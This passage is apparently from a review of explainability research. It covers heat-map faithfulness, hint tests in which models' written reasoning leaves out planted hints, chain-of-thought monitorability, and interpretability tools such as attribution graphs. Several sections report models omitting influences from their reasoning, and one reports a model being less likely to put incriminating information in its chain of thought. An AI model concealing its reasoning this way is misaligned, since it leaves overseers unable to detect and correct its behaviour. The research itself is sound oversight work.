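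*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and only if the model was trained to handle those interventions. For example, if the test hides words, the model must have seen inputs with hidden words during training. By this standard, most removal tests on ordinary networks are invalid. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the measures of faithfulness in use are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, which any method with the completeness property passes automatically. A vendor's claim that an explanation is "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test.

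Heat maps did much worse on newer models that answer questions about medical images. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided chest X-rays into 256 patches, covered each patch in turn and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. They compared these shifts with attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each patch. For three versions of the MedGemma model, the correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted patches were, if anything, slightly less important than the rest. Integrated Gradients did no better. On another data set, the correlations for the same models were near zero.

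The LLaVA-RAD model had a positive correlation of 0.14, but this was because it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, which left hardly any effect for a heat map to match. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers served as controls. Their Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, which suggests that the overlap test can detect a good map. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report the patch-by-patch correlation for these classifiers, so the controls support the overlap result more than the causal one.

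Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map can warn a hospital that a prediction is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per network there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the heat map inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

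When a correct positive finding from the training hospital was compared with an incorrect one, the correct finding had the higher E in only 48% or 52% of pairs, depending on the network. The network's confidence was higher for the correct finding in 65% or 66% of pairs. Adding E to an error detector based on confidence improved it by no more than about one percentage point at any site. In Hanoi, adding E made the detector worse for the convolutional network, because findings whose maps were concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi.

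Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test on both networks, so its heat maps were not simply noise. A false alarm usually came from strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence was also in the chest, so even a faithful map could look reassuring. Other measures of a heat map might do better than E, but the result weakens the case for asking clinicians whether maps look sensible. In *PulmoX-Net*, for example, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5, but all the maps came from correctly classified X-rays.

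*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features that represent patterns in a language model's activations, then changed each feature and observed the effect. SHAP's scores correlated moderately with the size of the effect, at 0.26 to 0.28, but did not correlate significantly with its direction. Bilodeau and colleagues derived the same weakness mathematically. An engineer might use such scores to choose which features to test, but not to predict whether increasing one would raise or lower the output.

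### Finding faults with attributions

Defenders of attributions can accept most of these results, because they use the scores to look for faults and can check whatever they find. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier trained to tell whether messages from online newsgroups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right for 92.4% of the test messages, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have trusted it. LIME measured how removing words and putting them back changed the classifier's probabilities, which revealed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the data set. It would not have worked on real documents about the two subjects.

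More test data from the same source would not have exposed the fault, because those messages had the same quirk. LIME's scores only had to be accurate enough to lead the developer to suspicious words, which the developer could then delete to see whether the prediction changed. Similarly, the clinicians who reviewed PulmoX-Net's maps noticed that the network appeared to attend to image artefacts in 9% of them. A developer could test this by covering each artefact and rerunning the network.

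Attributions may also help monitor a whole fleet or hospital. Chapagai and colleagues found that heat maps for the same disease often changed when a network moved to a new hospital, which could alert staff that conditions differ. The direction of the change varied with the disease and the network, so staff would still need labelled cases to check whether the decisions had become less reliable.

This defence does not justify using a sensible heat map as evidence that a system is safe. In the braking case, if Grad-CAM had highlighted the shadow, an engineer would have had an obvious reason to edit the shadow out and run the system again. The engineer would have needed to run the same test even if Grad-CAM had highlighted the pedestrian, because a single coarse cell could have covered both the pedestrian's feet and the shadow.

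## Experiments on the written reasoning of language models

A chain of thought gives users an explanation in ordinary sentences instead of a heat map. Researchers test whether it is faithful by changing either the question or the reasoning itself.

### The hint test

In the earlier drug question, the patient's weight, the daily amount per kilogram and the two doses give 70 × 2 / 2 = 70 milligrams. A tester gives a model four options, and it correctly chooses 70 milligrams. The tester then asks again, adding that a senior consultant believes the answer is 140. If the model now chooses 140, the consultant's opinion probably caused the change. In its written reasoning, the model may give that opinion as a reason, or it may just multiply 70 by 2, leave out the division and arrive at 140. A pharmacist reading the second version would see a careless mistake and would not learn that the model had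 followed the consultant's opinion.

The tester repeats this with many questions, keeps only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option, and calculates

faithfulness rate = (moved answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all moved answers)

A low rate of mentioning the planted hints is strong evidence that the written reasoning leaves out causes of the answer. A high rate is weaker evidence that the reasoning is complete, because the test covers only the planted hints and the model may still omit other influences.

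Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For example, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged worked examples so that the correct options followed a pattern. These features swayed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this in less than 2% of cases.

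### Twelve open-weight models

Those figures are for two models from early 2025. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from nine families. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random.

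The five text hints changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then classified the reasoning in each case as relying on the hint or not acknowledging it as a reason.

| Hint | What it told the model | Answers moved | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
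| Metadata | A tag marked this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion weights, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. The newer of two DeepSeek models had a higher rate than the older one, as did the newer of two Qwen models. Young concludes that training matters more than size. This is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of training.

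A model's average also hides large differences between hints. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% overall, but it acknowledged the grader hint in 96.4% of cases and the professor's opinion in only 24.2%. A hospital worried about a model deferring to senior staff would learn little from the overall score.

The models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Young had expected them to mention subtle hints, such as metadata, least often. Young suggests that developers may have trained models to flag ethical violations, but the experiment did not test this.

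Some of the unacknowledged cases may not be unfaithful. Any added sentence can change a model's answer by accident, sometimes to the hinted option, and faithful reasoning would not mention a hint whose content had no effect. The sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It only reordered the options so that the hinted one came first, and 186 answers changed. If a similar number changed by accident after the consistency hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. This matters less for the other hints, which changed far more answers.

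DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different criteria for an acknowledgement. Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. Young found no consistent relationship across 12 models between the typical length of a model's reasoning and its faithfulness.

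All of these hints were misleading. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025), who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test that uses only misleading hints may therefore overstate how complete the reasoning is when a hint is correct.

### Three ways of scoring the same text

The result depends considerably on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases and reports rates that differ by up to 12.9 percentage points. The simplest method searches the reasoning for 38 patterns of words, such as a reference to what the professor suggested, and gives a rate of 74.4%. The second accepts everything the word search finds and sends the remaining cases to a panel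 of three language models, which raises the rate to 82.6%. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judges every case, and the rate is 69.7%.

Most of the gap comes from reasoning that mentions the hint without clearly relying on it. A model might write that a professor favours option B, work through the problem and arrive at B. The word search counts this as faithful, while the Claude judge may classify it as unfaithful because the text presents the calculation as the reason for the answer. For the professor hint, the faithfulness rate was 97.3% with the combined method and 53.9% with Claude. In 883 cases, only the combined method classified the reasoning as faithful, and in two cases only Claude did.

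Young measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which two methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random at its usual rate. For the professor hint, pₒ is 0.565 and pₑ is about 0.537, so κ is only 0.06. For the grader hint, κ is 0.42, which statisticians usually call moderate.

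The choice of method changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the combined method but seventh under the Claude-based method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third. These shifts are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings are stable. A buyer can compare two vendors' faithfulness rates only if the same method produced both.

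### Hints that the final answer leaves out

Reasoning models produce their reasoning and final answer as separate texts, and many users read only the answer. When Young searched both texts for words related to the hints, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, with such words in 95.5% of the reasoning texts and 72.5% of the answers.

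Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examines where hint words appeared in a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases. They appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The professor hint, which had one of the lowest scores under the Claude judge, was the one models most often mentioned in both texts.

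The size of this gap is uncertain. The word lists include common terms such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long chain of thought for unrelated reasons. The answers are much shorter, and the question told models to select exactly one option, so an answer may omit the hint only because it omits all the reasoning. Young describes the pattern as suppression in one paper and suggests in the other that it is a by-product of training that rewards only correct answers. In either case, an investigator who has only the final answer will miss many influences that the reasoning text reveals.

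In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models and found that their reasoning mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the hint did not influence the model. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models notice hints and choose not to report them. But the original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have noticed the hint only when it processed that question again, after it had already answered.

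Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they reported hints. When instructed to look for hints and report them, they did so in 100% of the trials with a hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of the trials without one. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points, and the models followed misleading hints more often. Mehta identified reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply like "I notice no hints" could have counted as a report, which may have inflated both percentages.

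### Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests change the question, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues changed the model's written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and then had the model answer from the altered text.

In the drug example, the correct reasoning calculates a daily amount of 140 milligrams and then divides it by two. A tester could delete the second step and require an immediate answer. If the model still gives 70, it did not need to write out the division. The tester could also change the daily amount to 160. An answer of 80 would show that the model had used the number in the text, while an answer of 70 would mean that it had reached the result some other way or had corrected the mistake without saying so.

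Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied greatly from task to task. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, adds that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning in the same tests. This makes sense if a stronger model can solve more of the problem without writing anything.

Researchers have since refined these interventions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) divides each chain of thought into tenths and has the model answer after each additional tenth, to show when the answer settles. Ye and colleagues (2026), whose work Young summarises, report that reasoning influences the answer less and less after 70% to 85% of its length. Tutek and colleagues (2025) remove the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights rather than changing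 the text. According to Šekrst, the answer depended on some steps, while others were decorative.

Tests that alter a chain of thought have a weakness similar to that of heat-map tests that blank out pixels. The model is continuing a text that it might never have written, so its reaction to a crude mistake may not show how it uses its own reasoning. It can also recover deleted information from other sentences. If the patient's weight appears in three places, deleting one may change nothing even though the model relied on the weight.

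### How much a single step matters

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this problem by leaving every step as the model wrote it. They stop the reasoning at a given point, let the same model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then repeat this after the next step. The change is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, the training of systems through rewards:

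A(s, a) = P(original answer | s, a) − P(original answer | s)

s is the question and all the reasoning so far, and a is the next step. If 26 of 50 continuations that start just before a step reach the original answer, and 47 of 50 that start just after it do, the step's estimated advantage is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Those percentages match one of their examples, a geometry problem from a mathematics competition. At one point the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences read like routine self-checking, and their wording doesn't show that only one of them affected the answer.

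If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from fifty continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about seven percentage points, so a response with hundreds of steps would show many apparent jumps by chance. Du and colleagues look for shifts that last across neighbouring steps, and call a step consequential only if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points.

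Du and colleagues applied this to Qwen3 models working on mathematics problems. For the smallest model, with its long reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential. They then asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and scored each judge on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking scores about 0.02. Because the advantages are estimates, even a judge that knew the true advantages could reach only about 0.5 to 0.6. The best untrained judge scored one ninth of that ceiling on problems from the main benchmarks and one sixth on a benchmark reserved for testing.

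Training helped, but mainly when the response ended in a wrong answer. Trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on these responses, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in a correct answer. When they flagged the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, 55% to 60% of their choices were correct in responses with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in responses with correct answers. Du and colleagues note that an easy cue may explain part of the difference, because the smaller models often settled on a wrong answer only when they wrote it down at the end.

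Du and colleagues did not test human mathematicians or judges with more than about 30 billion weights, and either might do better. Untrained judges improved with size, but trained judges hardly did, which suggests that the text may contain little usable information about which steps mattered.

A step with zero advantage can still affect the answer. Suppose a model answers the drug question correctly every time, wherever the tester restarts it. The step "70 × 2 = 140" then has zero advantage, because the model would have produced it or an equivalent step anyway. Yet if the tester changes the 140 to 160, the answer may become 80. That would show that the model uses the number, even though writing it down did not make the correct answer more likely. Du and colleagues accept this and consider their measure most informative for problems at the edge of a model's ability.

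The same caution applies to their comparison of weaker and stronger models. When the smallest model used its long reasoning mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But every continuation includes new reasoning, so the model may have been reliable because of the steps it had yet to write.

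The researchers also combined their method with a hint test. The smallest model, now in its long reasoning mode, judged 100 personal disputes in which most readers had blamed the person telling the story. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the question suggested that this person was not to blame, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most of those responses, the hint had already fixed the verdict, so even a sentence mentioning the hint did not change it.

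Using this method in an investigation takes a lot of computation, about 15,000 continuations for a response with 300 steps. The investigator must also be able to restart the same version of the model from any point in its reasoning.

### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue that developers and users should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation. According to Šekrst's summary of their work, the text often misrepresents the hidden computation behind the model's conclusion, yet people in medicine and law increasingly rely on it. Šekrst compares the reasoning of a strong model to a press release issued after the decision.

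According to Young, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be informative even when it is not fully faithful. Du and colleagues cite METR and separate work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box* that a model can carry out several reasoning steps in its activations, with earlier layers finding an intermediate result and later layers using it. But a standard model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take before it produces the next word. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it back and start again from the first layer. In a long enough calculation, the text therefore has to carry information that the model could not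 have worked out in a single pass through its layers.

Following a hint requires no such calculation, because a model can give the professor's answer immediately and then write any argument that fits. Pan and colleagues also describe a comparison of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. It often made a negligible difference on knowledge tests such as MMLU, which supplied 300 of Young's 498 questions. The hint experiments therefore show that written reasoning can omit an influence the model did not need to write about, but they are much weaker evidence about the intermediate numbers in a long calculation.

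Most of the disagreement is about how complete an explanation has to be. Barez and colleagues are right if it has to reflect everything that produced the answer. A chain of thought that omits the consultant's opinion fails that standard even if its arithmetic influenced the result. METR makes the more modest claim that the text, like a heat map, can reveal faults, although the absence of visible faults proves little. If the reasoning for a dose contains "70 × 2 = 160", a pharmacist can correct the error, whatever else the text omits. If the reasoning mentions the consultant, the pharmacist has a good reason to ask again without the consultant's opinion.

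Even when a task requires written steps, the argument from necessity does not cover every sentence the model writes. A model may need to write out the arithmetic for a dose but not its reason for choosing the drug, so the calculation could be faithful while the stated reason is not. For the same reason, Faithful CoT guarantees only that the calculation is faithful. An auditor who knew that a task required written reasoning would still not know which sentences it required.

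Korbak and colleagues (2025), including researchers from several AI companies, called the ability to monitor written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. Šekrst lists the threats they identified. Training that rewards only correct answers may make the reasoning harder to read. Training on the reasoning text can make it look better without making it more faithful, and training on the final answers can have a similar indirect effect, because the same weights produce both. Developers may also build models that do more of their reasoning without producing text.

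### More reasoning without written steps

The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. Monitorability is broadly how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect relevant behaviour. The overview also states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

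The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique improved Astra's performance but also made the model reveal less of its "thinking". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers see less of Astra's reasoning in its visible text. She also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

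*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports an informal experiment on what models can do without writing out their reasoning. A researcher wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that require several facts in sequence, and instructed Astra and Sol to answer immediately. OpenAI's records contained no reasoning text for any of the 540 samples from each model. In one group of questions, the model had to identify a capital city, find the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The questions in this group differed in how they described the city.

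| How the question described the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| With the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| With Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 or 50 samples, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but Astra's lead over Sol is much larger. The researcher had made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers, although it may have skipped some of the intermediate steps. Pan and colleagues describe other models taking such shortcuts, sometimes by connecting the first fact directly to the last. Astra and Sol both failed every time on a cipher that they had to decode from a single worked example.

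The cause is in dispute. According to the researcher, OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater intelligence, not to training against written reasoning or to recurrence, a design that repeatedly runs activations through the same layers. The researcher finds this unconvincing because greater intelligence does not explain how a model fits more steps into its hidden computation. Recurrence would give the model several chances to retrieve a fact, and the activations it passes back can hold far more information than a single written word. The experiment did not test either explanation.

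A more systematic measure is the time horizon without a chain of thought, which is how long people take to complete tasks that a model solves half the time without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models released between 2019 and 2026 on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering.

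*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without chain of thought between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Earlier models had reached only about two or three minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same project had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

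The range is wide partly because the tasks have become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks used in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which leaves too few failures to locate the halfway point precisely. The average also hides differences between tasks. For example, Astra often fails questions that require linking several facts, which a person who knew those facts could answer in under two minutes.

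These results weaken the argument from necessity for models like Astra, because fewer tasks now require them to write out their steps. The results do not show that Astra's written reasoning is unfaithful, since a model that can solve a problem without text may still use the text it writes. But evidence that an older model needed to write out a calculation does not show that its successor needs to. Redwood Research recommends that AI companies track this time horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning their models could do without revealing it. The tests need little computing power, so a company could run them on each new version.

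## Measurements of the computation inside neural networks

When a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down, an investigator has to examine its activations. Anyone who has the weights can record them, but a person can learn as little from the resulting list of numbers as from the printed multiplications of the braking software. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published two methods for making these numbers readable. Attribution graphs, from 2025, show how patterns inside a network influenced one another as it produced an output. Natural language autoencoders, from 2026, describe a single set of activations in words.

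### Building an attribution graph

A readable graph needs units that a person can understand. Many neurons, the small units in each layer, are hard to understand because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to imitate part of the first. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the blocks of neurons. Its units are also known as features, but they lie inside the network, unlike the input features that SHAP and LIME score. Training minimises

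Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + (penalty for active features)

where yₗ is the output of the neurons in layer l, ŷₗ is the transcoder's imitation of it, and the sum runs over all layers. Because of the penalty, only about a hundred features are active at each word, although the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. Typical labels are "Michael Jordan" and "say a sport".

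A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its neurons. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy words did not inflate the figure.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in at every step and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected replacement model then matches the original model's output exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a curve's tangent, which agrees with the curve at one point and may differ from it elsewhere.

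Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct influence of one feature on another easy to calculate:

influence of s on t = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is how strongly feature s is active, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection from s to t on this prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it, so the graph fully accounts for each feature's activity.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model predicted "basketball" with 65% confidence, and the graph shows two main paths to that word. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts at the name and promotes basketball. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing the group of features on each path in the original model. Suppressing either group changed the prediction a great deal but affected the other group much less, as expected if the paths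 run in parallel.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the model adding 36 and 59 by combining several paths. One path uses only the last digits and computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with varying precision and arrive at about 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. A person adding on paper would instead add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the one and then add the tens.

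The last-digit path relies on features for particular pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which work like entries in a table. The network needs this intermediate step because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. A single feature that recognised every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Those two problems contain the same first numbers and the same second numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature's totals add up to the same amount for each pair of problems. If the total passes the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also pass for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and neither of those equals 5.

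Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a last digit of 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The interventions therefore support the division into paths better than they support any exact account of what happens when one path fails.

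When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one. This explanation does not match the computation in the graph, although it justifies the answer, since the method does give 95, and most readers would find it plausible. The model probably learned to describe addition from texts that explain the school method, but learned to add by being corrected on its results. Nothing in ordinary training forces these two skills to agree.

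Hint tests show that written reasoning can leave out a cause that the tester planted. In this case, the explanation can be compared with a measurement of the model's internal steps. However, the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and continued from that text, the written carry might well have influenced the result. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's later account of how it reached an answer, but weaker evidence against relying on a chain of thought.

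### Gaps in the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain. The researchers combine related features into groups by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. An auditor looking at the final diagram therefore relies on the researchers' choice of groups and labels.

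The graph also shows the errors that the researchers add back, as nodes with nothing leading into them. When an important influence comes from an error node, the auditor can see that something affected the output but cannot trace it further back. By Kuznietsov and colleagues' standard, the causal chain breaks there.

Another gap is that the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why, because it holds attention patterns fixed. For example, the model completed the test prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces each of these letters to its word, but "National" has almost no influence in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by directing attention. Their interventions could not have revealed this influence because they also hold attention fixed.

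A graph also covers only one prompt. Researchers can calculate the connections between features for all prompts at once, but many of the strongest ones link features that are never active together and so never affect an output. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out much of this interference and used the remaining connections to study how the model adds small numbers in general, but they did not get a comparable picture of the whole model.

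Some researchers now argue that the second network is unnecessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in the model Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

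In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. However, testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

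If these findings hold up, researchers could trace a computation through the original neurons without having to check whether a replacement works the same way. The computation's size would still be an obstacle, because an auditor might understand every part and still be unable to follow the whole, as with the 50,000 short rules. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

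### Turning activations into text

An investigator may only need to know what a model's activations contained at one moment, not how the whole computation worked. Tools called lenses describe those contents as a list of words. The Jacobian lens uses averaged gradients to estimate which words the activations at a middle layer would make more likely. For the question about Belgrade's airport, a good lens would show the inventor's name before the model started counting its letters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that finds such intermediate results more reliably, mainly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat this finding as preliminary.

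Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start by running the target model on ordinary text and recording its activations at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through. They then use two more copies of the same model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 word pieces. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. If it succeeds, the description must have contained most of the information. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

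FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original set of activations, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average of h over many texts, and E means the average over the test data. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations' average squared distance is 10 from h̄ and 3 from their reconstructions, the score is 0.7.

Untrained copies fail at this task because the verbalizer has never received activations in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read text snippets and summarise what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each. Training the two copies on these summaries raised the FVE to 0.3–0.4. The verbalizer then wrote new descriptions and received higher rewards when the reconstructor rebuilt the activations from them more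 accurately. The reconstructor was trained on its own errors at the same time. The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

This reward does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To check the finished systems for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

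### Changing the output by editing the description

A description can match a model's activations and still describe something that has no effect on the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this in Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyme that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

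They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the old and new descriptions into activations, and the difference between the two results, Δ, gave the direction of the change. They then added it to the model's real activations h:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

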